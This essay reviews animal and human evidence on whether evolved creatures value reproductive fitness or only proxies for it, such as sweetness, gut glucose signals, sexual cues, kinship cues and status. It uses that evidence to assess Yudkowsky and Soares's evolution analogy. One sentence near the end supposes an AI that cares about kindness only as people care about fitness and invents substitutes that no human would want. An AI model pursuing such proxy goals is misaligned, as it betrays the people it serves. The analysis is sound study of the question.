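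The fitness term survived in this experiment partly because the experimenters defined fitness as the number of steps an agent spent without hunger, and the agent could sense its hunger at every step. No sense organ registers inclusive fitness, and some of it arrives decades after the act that produced it, through the children of relatives whom the animal may never meet. In a real animal, hunger is a proxy for fitness, as thirst is, so the best reward function that Singh and colleagues found would correspond to an animal with two proxies and no weight on fitness itself.

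## Experiments on taste and sexual desire

An experimenter can look up a simulated agent's rewards, but biologists have to offer an animal choices to find out what it wants. Sweetness suits this method well because they can supply a sweet taste without calories, give sugar to an animal that cannot taste it, and compare species with different diets.

### Cats and hummingbirds

Most mammals taste sweetness with a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Cats don't seem to taste sweetness. According to *Cats and Carbohydrates*, cats offered both plain water and sugar water do not distinguish the two.

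Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to the gene for T1R2. The cat's version is missing 247 DNA letters, so the code after the gap is misread and ends too early. The researchers found T1R3 in cats' taste buds but no sign of T1R2. Six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion. Dogs have an intact gene and like sugar, so the cat's gene must have broken after the ancestors of cats and dogs separated.

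A taste for sugar is of little use to an animal that eats only meat. Li and colleagues found several other mutations in the gene, which suggests that selection no longer maintains it. They could not tell whether ancestral cats first stopped eating plants or first lost the ability to taste sugar. Diet predicts the loss only loosely. *A Matter of Taste* reports that several lineages of carnivores lost the receptor independently, but the ferret and the Canadian otter still have an intact gene.

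The lineage of hummingbirds, which live on nectar, lost its sweet taste and later regained it. Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, searched the genomes of ten bird species for the sweet-receptor gene T1R2 and found it in none, so an ancestor of birds had probably lost it. They then tested birds' taste receptors in cultured cells. The savoury receptors of chickens and swifts responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein, while the hummingbird's responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* dates the change to at least 22 million years ago, after the ancestors of hummingbirds had separated from those of swifts.

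Baldwin and colleagues then in effect tested sweetness as a proxy for food value. They offered captive ruby-throated hummingbirds sucrose and erythritol, a sweetener that has no food value but activates the birds' receptor. The birds, three or four in each comparison, drank both equally. They rejected water after three or four licks, or about a quarter of a second, which is too fast for digestion to have influenced them. Wild Anna's hummingbirds were also strongly attracted to erythritol. Neither species liked aspartame, which tastes sweet to people but does not activate the hummingbird receptor. The wild birds also rejected sucralose, which does activate the receptor, so the receptor does not fully explain their preferences.

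When nectar became a valuable food for hummingbirds, selection again produced a liking for whatever activates a sensor on the tongue. Like the human sensor, the new one responds to erythritol, which does not feed the bird. But the wild birds had only 15 minutes with each pair of drinks, so they had little chance to learn that erythritol was useless as food. Longer experiments on mice suggest that having time to learn this matters.

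### Sugar that mice cannot taste

A target test for calories has to vary the calories while keeping the taste the same. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) did this in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, using mice that lacked the gene *Trpm5*, which taste cells need to signal sweetness. Sugar water should taste much like plain water to these mice.

After the mice had time to learn what each bottle contained, they drank from the bottle associated with sucrose more than 80 per cent of the time, de Araujo told the Duke Chronicle (*Study low cal foods may induce hunger*, 2008). As a control, the experimenters replaced the sugar with sucralose. Scientific American reports that normal mice still drank more of the sweetened water than of the plain water, while the sweet-blind mice did not. Sucrose also caused the sweet-blind mice to release dopamine in the ventral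 striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward, as tasty food normally does.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar result with a different procedure. Sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of the apparatus and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups later chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. A third group, in which the experimenters had destroyed one type of neuron in the hypothalamus, chose it 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

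De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice preferred sucrose only for its calories. If so, normal mice resemble the mixed eater in the food example, who gives weight to both sweetness and calories.

### The sensor in the gut

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, found that calories do not explain why mice prefer sugar to artificial sweetener. They gave nine normal mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations equally attractive to mice. At first the mice drank from both bottles at similar rates, but by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

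The researchers then replaced the glucose with MDG, a molecule so similar to glucose that the gut absorbs it in the same way, although the body cannot use it for energy. Five mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener. Fructose, which does supply energy, produced no such preference. The four substances cover every combination of energy and gut signal:

| Substance | Supplies energy | Activates the gut's glucose pathway | Mice learn to prefer it |
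|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The mice's preferences match the gut signal rather than the energy content. The signal depends on SGLT1, a protein in the intestinal wall that carries glucose and MDG, but not fructose, into cells. It travels from the intestine along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem.

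When Tan and colleagues silenced these neurons in six mice, the mice still preferred sweet drinks to water, but they now drank as much acesulfame K as sugar. In effect, they now sought only sweetness. The researchers also tested the effect of activating the brainstem neurons. They offered mice two artificially sweetened drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and added a drug that activated the neurons to the less sweet one. The share that eight mice drank from that bottle rose from 18 to 61 per cent. In eight mice whose neurons did not respond to the drug, it barely changed, from 19 to 21 per cent. The first group had come to prefer a drink that was less sweet and no more nourishing.

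In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) identified the cells in the intestine that detect the sugar. They bred mice in which green light silences these cells and delivered the light through a flexible fibre in the gut. With the light on, five control mice took 90.8 per cent of their drink from the sucrose bottle rather than the sucralose bottle. Eight mice with the light-sensitive cells took only 58.9 per cent from it. These mice drank as much in total as before, and they preferred sucrose again once the light was off.

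The route to the brain is less certain than the behaviour. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) also found that glucose in the gut affects the brain through SGLT1 and the vagus nerve (*Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*). But *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the branches of the vagus below the diaphragm had been cut, so there may be more than one pathway.

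The body appears to have a separate check for fat. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice at first preferred the sweetener acesulfame K to a fatty emulsion, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the emulsion. They also came to prefer fat to sugar with the same number of calories, so energy cannot explain that preference either.

One result does look more like evidence of a concern for energy itself. *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* compared how much female mice ate with and without access to chocolate. Normal mice on a fatty diet ate 16 kilocalories a day, and 18 when they also had chocolate. Mice without *Trpm5* ate 13 in both cases, because they ate less of the fatty food when they ate some chocolate. Their bodies evidently regulated total energy. But they might do this using other cues, such as hormones or the fullness of the stomach, and the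 comparison does not separate energy from those cues.

### Sweetness and nourishment in people

Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose to argue that people want a taste rather than the energy it once indicated. The mouse experiments suggest that this is too simple. If people have the same gut sensor, a sucralose drink satisfies the want for sweetness but not the want that depends on the sensor, while a sugary drink satisfies both. Sugary cola does supply energy, so when someone drinks too much of it, the mismatch is between energy and fitness rather than between taste and energy.

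A second check makes an animal harder to fool because a substitute has to pass both, but such a substitute is possible. Tan and colleagues suggest developing sweeteners that activate the gut pathway as well as the tongue, which they hope would reduce people's craving for sugar.

The experiments also show how hard it is to establish that an animal values a target. In 2008 the target test for calories seemed to succeed, because sweet-blind mice chose sugar over water. A finer test in 2020 separated calories from the glucose signal, and the mice's choices followed the signal. At least in that choice, the mice valued another proxy rather than the target. Even a clear success would have shown only that they valued calories, not that they valued fitness.

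There is much less evidence about people. Buchanan and colleagues grew intestinal tissue from one human donor and found that sucrose and MDG made it release glutamate, which carries the sugar signal in mice, but sucralose did not. Tan and colleagues point out that the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and eats more than 100 today, and that four decades of artificial sweeteners have hardly reduced consumption. Consumption would stay high if sweeteners left a desire unsatisfied, but habit and the food industry's heavy use of sugar could also explain it. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

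In a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their tastes and cravings. For example, a man might give up butter after a heart attack. But he probably does so to stay alive and out of hospital, so his diet is not evidence that he values nourishment for its own sake, let alone reproductive fitness.

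### Beaks, bottles and sexual desire

Sexual desire responds to a partner's face, body, smell, touch and behaviour, and to memories and fantasies of these. Conception happens later, and people cannot sense it. Selection could therefore tie desire only to cues that usually accompanied a chance of conceiving.

An artificial cue can provoke a stronger response than the natural one, and biologists call such a cue a supernormal stimulus. The classic example comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen's early experiments on the colour of the spot had design flaws, but Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated them in 2009 and again found that chicks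 preferred red.

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported seeing male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. A bottle is a kind of proxy test, since a male gets no offspring from either mounting it or ignoring it. The males mounted the bottles anyway, losing time they could have spent looking for females.

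The beetles are weak evidence about goals because a male may only have a reflex that the right colour and texture set off, in which case he does not want anything. Testing whether he prefers a fertile female to an infertile one that looks the same would be no more informative, because he could not tell them apart. Photographs arouse people even though they know that nobody can conceive a child with a photograph. Ignorance cannot explain their arousal, so it is better evidence than the beetles' behaviour that desire is for something other than reproduction.

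### Contraception

Contraception leaves the cues for sexual desire largely unchanged but removes most of the chance of conception. Suppose a couple value a month of sex at 1 and don't want a child this year, so a conception is worth −3 to them. Without contraception, they have a 0.2 probability of conceiving each month they have sex. The month is then worth 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, which is still better than abstaining at 0, so they have sex and conceive as often as a couple who have the same amount of sex and want a baby. With contraception, the month is worth 1, so they use contraception and have no child.

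As long as sex led to conception, a strong enough desire for sex could produce pregnancies whether or not people wanted children. This is the standard account of contraception as an evolutionary mismatch.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* challenges this account. Sotala argues that desire for sex was never enough by itself, because children die unless someone looks after them for years. He lists three things that people want for their own sake: sex, having children, and caring for and protecting children, including other people's. He also argues that people have always weighed children against other things they value, and that they had ways to limit their families long before modern contraception.

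Sotala's evidence is infanticide in foraging societies, taken from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry young children and keep feeding them until well into their teens, and they have small families. Farmers can put children to work and have larger families. He thinks contraception brought people in farming cultures closer to the conditions in which humans evolved by giving them a way around taboos on infanticide.

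This evidence supports Sotala's claim that selection could not rely on sex alone. In the calculation above, a couple who still valued a child at −3 after the birth might not raise it, and would then leave no descendants however often they conceived. But a mother who can carry only one small child between camps may raise more children in total if she abandons a baby born too soon after the last, so infanticide does not show that parents' choices went against fitness.

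Infanticide also differs from contraception in that parents decide after the baby is born, when its face and cries may move them to care for it. Couples who use contraception decide before there is a baby to respond to. Ancestors who desired sex and became attached to babies could have left many descendants even if they had little wish for children beforehand. Reliable contraception makes family size depend much more on that wish, which selection may have had less opportunity to strengthen.

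Commenting on the post, Leo Gao accepted that sex is only one of several drives that lead people to have children, but said these drives now produce fewer children than they did in ancestral conditions. Sotala answered that birth rates began falling relatively recently, and he gave more weight to the fact that most individuals still want children.

Contraception therefore works as a proxy test for sex but not as a target test. Many people who use it already have children or plan to have them later. Even for a couple who never want children, the −3 in the calculation is a total that could include some positive value for the child itself.

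## Whether people care about their children, their kin or their genes

A child carries half of each parent's genes, but a parent who loves the child may not care about the genes. Suppose two couples discover that a hospital switched their babies ten years ago. A mother who loved the child she raised only as a way of copying her genes would consider those ten years of care wasted and transfer her devotion to the other child. Most mothers would presumably go on loving the child they had raised and want him to do well, even though he doesn't carry their genes.

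Many parents whose babies were swapped at birth would also want to find their biological child, whom they have never known. That wish looks more like a concern with genes, although a mother might simply feel responsible for a baby she carried and gave birth to. Researchers cannot swap babies to test this, but they can compare how people treat siblings who differ in how closely they are related to them and how long they lived together.

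### How people recognise a brother or sister

Inclusive fitness depends on relatedness, which people cannot perceive directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue that a child cannot learn from experience which cues indicate relatedness, because checking a cue would require already knowing who the child's relatives are. They conclude that people must inherit a sensitivity to cues that reliably indicated relatedness in ancestral groups.

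Lieberman and colleagues proposed two such cues. The first is seeing one's mother look after a newborn, who is almost certainly a sibling. A younger child never saw its older siblings as newborns, so it has to rely on the second cue, how long they have lived together. In their model, the brain combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness, which affects how much people help a sibling and how strongly the idea of sex with that sibling repels them.

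More than 600 people answered questions about their families. In the study of helping, 154 of them reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others rated or ranked their disgust at imagined sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked sibling incest among other kinds of wrongdoing. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of years the siblings had lived together in childhood.

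| Measure | Without the maternal cue | With the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|
| Help given and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had the maternal cue helped a younger sibling a good deal, however long they had lived together. People without it helped more the longer they had lived with the sibling, and reached the same level of help after 14 to 18 years. A stable or strict family could also produce such correlations, but Lieberman and colleagues found that moral opposition to incest rose only with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex.

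This does not yet establish what people want, because they might value relatedness and use a shared childhood as evidence of it, just as someone recognises a friend by his face but wants his company. If so, learning that a brother was adopted should cancel the effect of having grown up with him. But among people who believed that their sibling was a stepsibling or adopted, more years together still went with more help and more sexual aversion. Over the whole sample, years together predicted most of the measures after the researchers controlled for beliefs about relatedness, while beliefs predicted few of them after they controlled for years together.

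The maternal cue is less clear evidence because its score includes a belief about kinship. The researchers scored it as positive if people had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the study of helping with six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. In the five samples from outside Argentina, the correlation between help and years of living together was between 0.35 and 0.63 for people without the maternal cue. For people with the cue, it was not reliably different from zero in any of the five. The Argentine sample showed the same pattern more weakly.

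Relatedness also had its own effect, unlike in most of the earlier analyses. In the pooled data from Belgium and one of the Californian samples, the estimates imply that a full sibling received about 0.5 points more help than an unrelated one with the same history. Living together for eighteen years added about as much for people without the maternal cue. In the pooled data from Hawaii and the other Californian sample, relatedness added about 0.4 points and eighteen years of living together added about 0.9.

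The effect of relatedness is the best evidence in these studies that people give some weight to kinship itself, but it could also come from an unmeasured cue, such as resemblance or smell. Belding's ground squirrels that grow up together are equally peaceful as adults whether or not they are related, but sisters that grow up apart are less aggressive to each other than unrelated females are. Later work suggests that they recognise each other by scent.

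A person concerned with relatedness should also distinguish full siblings from half-siblings, whose relatedness is only 1/4. Sznycer and colleagues expected that seeing one's father care for a newborn might help people tell the two apart, but they found no effect of this care on helping. They caution that few people in their samples had seen only their mother care for a newborn, so some comparisons were too weak to detect a modest effect.

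Studies disagree somewhat about how widely the time spent living together matters. According to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, it had more influence than genetic relatedness on how siblings in such families got on. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* did not find the expected effect for opposite-sex siblings, but it had little data on the point.

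### When the cue and the relationship come apart

Ancestral children would have done well by helping whoever they grew up with. If nine in ten of the children who grew up with a given child were full siblings and the tenth was unrelated, their average relatedness to that child was 0.45. By Hamilton's rule, selection would then favour helping any of them when the benefit was more than about 2.2 times the cost. If the child could identify full siblings with certainty, selection would favour helping them when the benefit was more than twice the cost, so the ability to detect relatedness itself would have been only a slight improvement.

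The rule misfires when unrelated children share a home. Many nesting birds treat any chick in the nest as their own, and cuckoos exploit this by laying eggs in those birds' nests. To return to the food example, an adopted brother raised in the same house is like sucralose, because he provides the cue without the relatedness. A full brother raised elsewhere is like the oil, because he is related but doesn't provide the cue.

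Two societies brought up unrelated children together on a large scale. In northern Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl, raised her with their son and later married the two, a practice anthropologists call minor marriage. Arthur Wolf studied the subject for more than forty years and reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from official records. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) gives his main results. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 per cent more children than couples in minor marriages, who divorced 2.5 times as often. The differences were larger when the girl arrived before she was three.

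Wolf took this as support for Edward Westermarck's 1891 hypothesis that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. Critics have offered other explanations. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reports Leavitt's objection that families often treated the adopted girls harshly and neighbours ridiculed the marriages, either of which could make a marriage unhappy. According to Read, the children grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the marriage that they were not siblings, so they may have felt that they were breaking the incest taboo. The couples still had more than four children on average, which suggests reduced attraction rather than disgust.

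In Israel's collective farming communities, the kibbutzim, children of the same age lived in a communal house and saw their parents for a few hours a day. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages in the 1970s. According to the abstract of his 1971 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, none was between members of the same peer group. Shor and Simchai put the number at 14, but add that none of these couples had spent all of their first six years together. This low number may not mean much, since John Hartung reanalysed the data and found it close to what the availability of other partners would predict.

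Marriage records are weak evidence of desire, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim. A third of them recalled strong attraction to at least one peer they had grown up with, and another fifth recalled moderate attraction. Only two described an aversion, and only three reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Half of the 60 said they had not wanted to damage the group. Face-to-face interviews may have encouraged people to say what the researchers hoped to hear. Shor and Simchai also counted people as attracted to their peers if they recalled attraction to just one, and did not measure whether attraction to peers was weaker than attraction to outsiders.

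Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012 and found that men were less attracted to female peers they had lived with for longer, while women were more attracted to male peers they had lived with for longer. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10, the respondents rated sex between brother and sister 3.76 on average and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.86. Shor points out that these people had spent more of their childhood with their classmates than with their siblings. Time together therefore cannot explain the difference, and the incest taboo probably accounts for much of it.

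So what people know and are taught about kinship affects them, as do the cues that Lieberman and colleagues studied. But someone can accept a rule against incest without caring about genes. In *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, a large sample of people chose which of two cases of inbreeding they would rather avoid, and their choices closely followed the predictions of inclusive fitness theory. The paper leaves open whether cultural norms are responsible. Choices can follow inclusive fitness closely without anyone valuing it, as with the squirrels that adopted orphans in line with Hamilton's rule.

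### Adoption, donors and a child of one's own

Adopting an unrelated child does not give a couple more descendants. Couples who adopt rather than stay childless therefore show that they want the proxy, raising a child, independently of any wish to spread their genes.

A preference for a genetic child over an adopted one is an imperfect test of whether people care about the target, passing on their genes, because adoption differs in other ways too. It can involve long waits and official scrutiny, the child may no longer be a baby, and the couple miss the pregnancy. Donor conception is a closer comparison, because a woman who uses another woman's egg still goes through pregnancy and has a newborn, and clinics can choose a donor who looks like her. Yet couples usually turn to donors only when their own eggs or sperm have failed or are unlikely to work. This suggests that a genetic connection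 matters to many people, although they may value it for the family likeness, for its meaning to their own parents or because others treat it as real parenthood.

Wanting a genetic child, even strongly, is different from wanting copies of one's genes. A woman is as closely related to her identical twin's child as to her own, with a relatedness of 1/2 in both cases. If she wanted only copies of her genes, she would be as satisfied by her twin's baby as by her own, and glad to have avoided the pregnancy, but few childless twins would feel this way.

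Choosing among embryos tells us even less about whether parents care about relatedness, because each of a couple's embryos carries half of each parent's genes. Couples who prefer the embryo with the lowest risk of disease care about the child's health. A couple who wanted to spread their genes would choose the embryo likely to grow up to have the most children.

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use sperm and egg banks to argue that people don't care about spreading their genes. People compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate, and the banks pay donors instead of charging them.

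The rarity of sperm donation is better evidence than a couple's decision not to have a child, because a donor does not have to bring up the children. Suppose that donating would take a man 20 hours and lead to ten births. If he values each additional genetic child at more than two hours of his time, he should donate even without payment. Most men who could donate never try, so they appear to give such children very little weight.

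The calculation assumes that the only drawback of donating sperm is the time it takes. A man may also dislike the idea of having children who grow up without him, or fear that they will turn up in twenty years. These feelings show that the genetic connection matters to him, since he would not worry in the same way about a stranger's donation, but they would also make him avoid donating and so have fewer genetic children.

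Even men who do donate sperm may want the money or want to help a childless couple, rather than to spread their genes. To separate these motives, one would have to ask a donor whether he would mind if the clinic paid him the same amount but helped the couple just as well with an equally suitable stranger's sperm. A donor who minded would care about his own genetic contribution, or about something that goes with it, such as pride.

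### Offers that nobody can make yet

Thought experiments can separate genes from parenthood more completely. Soares imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a mechanism that uses reasoning to produce the same useful behavior, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food, but with more foresight. If your love of art made you attractive to mates, the offer would also make up for that loss. Soares would refuse, though a pure fitness-maximizer would accept.

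He also asks whether you would agree to die now if your atoms went into a machine that spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. Most people would find this abhorrent. Suppose a woman values the rest of her life at 100, and the machine would produce a million more copies of her genes than she would. If every copy counts equally, she would refuse only if she valued each one at less than 0.0001. But if her interest in descendants levels off after the first few, she could value having descendants at 50 in total and still refuse. She might also refuse because of what such a machine would do to everyone else.

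Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every disease and extends healthy life, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it and that it would eventually become ubiquitous. They conclude that people like having children and families but do not care about propagating DNA.

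The treatment has a large benefit, so accepting it shows only that parents value their children's health more than their DNA. In a stricter version, the treatment would leave health unchanged, and the question would be whether parents minded at all.

| Offer | What changes | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lose the enjoyment of art but keep its usefulness | A proxy is lost, while fitness stays the same or rises | A proxy test: refusing shows that art has weight |
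| Die so that a machine can spread one's genes | Fitness rises enormously and everything else is lost | Not a clean test of either kind: refusing at most limits the weight on fitness |
| Replace a child's DNA and improve the child's health | DNA is lost and health is gained | An uneven target test: accepting shows that health outweighs DNA |
| Replace a child's DNA and change nothing else | Only DNA is lost | A target test, if DNA is the target: indifference shows that DNA has no weight |

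Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may care robustly about propagating their genes. They suspect that some people who say they do are really competing with others, and would compete over DNA-free children if those became common. This adds to Soares's earlier warning that an AI that cared about kindness only the way people care about fitness would eventually invent substitutes for kindness that no human would want.

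### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 essay, objects that selection favours the spread of heritable traits through offspring, whatever material carries them, and that DNA was never the target. The word "gene" can mean a unit of heredity, as in Mendel's work, or a particular stretch of DNA. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, animals would pack extra copies of their genome into every cell, since this would take very few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even lose their nuclei. The essay grants that viruses and some stretches of DNA that copy themselves within the genome are partial exceptions.

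Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and then ask, "But genes, specifically?" The essay replies that passing on traits is what propagating one's genes means. Most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and mind, so on this view they already want, to some extent, what selection favours.

The point about molecules is correct, and it undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's replaced-DNA case as they describe it. They do not specify what the treated children would pass on. If the new machinery transmits every heritable difference that the DNA did, the parents have lost nothing that selection favoured, and their consent is no evidence of whether they value it. If everyone instead receives identical machinery, later generations will inherit nothing particular to their family. That version would test whether parents value what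 selection favoured, but it is much less obvious that they would be happy with it, since some might mind that their grandchildren would not take after anyone in the family.

The essay's claim about what people want is weaker. Selection acts on differences between individuals. A woman who hopes that the people of 2200 will be healthy, walk upright and talk may get her wish even if nobody in her family has another child, because nearly everyone's descendants will be like that. To want what selection favours, she would have to want her family's gene variants to become more common than her neighbours'. Hoping for a grandchild with her father's nose comes closer, but she may be satisfied with one such grandchild.

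A reader commenting on the essay accepted the point about heredity but noted that people produce babies at a rate far above chance and far below the maximum. Whether to call this "aligned" or "misaligned", the reader said, is a matter of interpretation. The essay's writer replied that selection could have made people keener on babies. Presumably, people with a stronger drive did worse at other things that help children survive, such as maintaining a community. If so, a moderate wish for children may have been best for fitness, and the fact that it is moderate does not show that selection failed to instil its target.

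Most parents value their children's welfare for its own sake, so it is too strong to say that people give no weight to anything selection rewarded. But hardly anyone seems to value inclusive fitness as a total. A person who did would count an identical twin's child as equal to her own, would favour a full brother she had never met over an adopted one, other things being equal, and would want to donate eggs. Most people's attachments depend on who brought them up and whom they brought up. People may also give a small weight to relatedness itself, which would be consistent with the extra help that full siblings received in the studies by Sznycer and colleagues and with couples' preference for their own eggs and sperm. No study or thought experiment described here can distinguish such a weight from a liking for family resemblance.

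## Population records on status and family size

Birth records measure fitness far better than they measure what people want. A woman with one child and a woman with six may want the same things and differ only in money, health or luck. But records cover whole populations over several generations, which no experiment can do. They can show whether something people want, such as status, still leads to more children, and whether people leave as many descendants as they could.

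### Status in nonindustrial societies

If people want status because it raised their ancestors' fitness, high-status men should have more children in societies without modern contraception. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) tested this by combining 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by the number of children born or surviving, or by factors that lead to children, such as the number of wives.

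The average correlation was 0.19, so status accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success. The kind of status and the way people got their food made little difference. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether status mattered less among foragers, who tend to be more equal than farmers. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, but this came from only 15 results. In other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80.

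High-status men gained mainly by having more children, and much less by losing fewer of them, though the two can go together. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane men in Bolivia who can win fights have more children within marriage than other men of their age. Men respected for their skill or character also have more children, and fewer of their children die.

Even a weak correlation can matter over many generations, so these results fit the view that the desire for status is a proxy goal. They don't show why men seek status, because a man who wanted it only as a way to have children could have contributed the same data as a man who wanted it for its own sake. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also suggest that if modern foragers are more equal than ancestral ones because they live on poor land, the link could have been stronger in the past.

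### Status in modern populations

Liu and Lummaa (2013) date biologists' interest in falling birth rates to Vining's 1986 challenge. He observed that in societies where birth rates had fallen or were falling, high-status families no longer had more children than others, despite their greater resources. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that wealth and status often go with more children in small-scale societies, but that many studies find no link or a negative one, especially where people depend on markets.

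One explanation, from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to limit their families when children would get in the way. This worked as long as wealth and status led to more surviving offspring. Today nearly all children survive, while parents can spend almost any amount on preparing them to compete for jobs. A rival explanation is that small families still raise fitness, but only in later generations, because a few well-placed children will have more descendants than many poor ones.

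Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the rival explanation on 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants up to 2009. For each living descendant, they estimated how many more children that person would have and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. They used the sum over all descendants as their measure of long-term fitness.

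People who grew up in small families got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more. The advantage lasted for at least two more generations and was largest in families that already had high status. But it did not bring more descendants. Members of families with seven or more children had slightly higher long-term fitness than members of families with one or two, even though more of them died young.

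Long-term fitness kept rising with the number of children the cohort members themselves had, with no sign of an ideal family size in the middle of the range. They had 1.7 children on average, so most could have left more descendants by having more. Inherited differences may have hidden some of the disadvantage of a large family, because parents who had many children could have passed on whatever made them do so. The results also come from one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state.

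Swedish parents who kept their families small therefore tended to have fewer descendants, but ones with higher status. This is what one would expect if they wanted successful children more than many descendants, though they may still have given some weight to the number. Some may have thought that a few successful children would do more for the family line, and they could hardly have known otherwise, since biologists were still debating the question in 2012.

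In some populations, higher status still goes with having more children. In the Uppsala cohort, the children of high-status parents had more children themselves. The effect was stronger for sons, because many low-status men remained childless. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies from industrial societies in which richer men have modestly more children, again largely because poorer men are more often childless.

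Military records give evidence about family size and mental ability, which differs from status but may help people gain it. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Compared with men whose IQ was 100, those in the lowest IQ group had 0.58 fewer children and those in the highest had 0.14 more. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a strong positive relationship between cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, but warns that other countries may differ.

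Childlessness among poorer men is weak evidence about their goals, because a man who cannot find a partner may want children as much as his married brother does. The pattern does suggest that status still affects men's opportunities to have children.

The link weakens or reverses in other comparisons. High status among the parents of the Uppsala cohort had no effect on how many children their grandchildren had. Their great-grandchildren had fewer children by 2009 than the great-grandchildren of low-status parents, mainly because high-status families started having children later. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that among Chilean women past childbearing age, those with higher socioeconomic positions had fewer children.

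### Whether foragers limited their families

Sotala argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, citing evidence of infanticide from two foraging peoples. The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert are another example. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that mothers carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, which delays their next pregnancies.

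Limiting births can increase the number of children who survive. If a woman with 20 childbearing years ahead of her gives birth every two years and 30 per cent of her children survive, she will raise three of her ten. If she gives birth every four years and 70 per cent survive, she will raise an average of 3.5 out of five. Ruth Mace writes in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that bred at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are close to the number that leaves the most descendants, though they also cite a study that disputes this.

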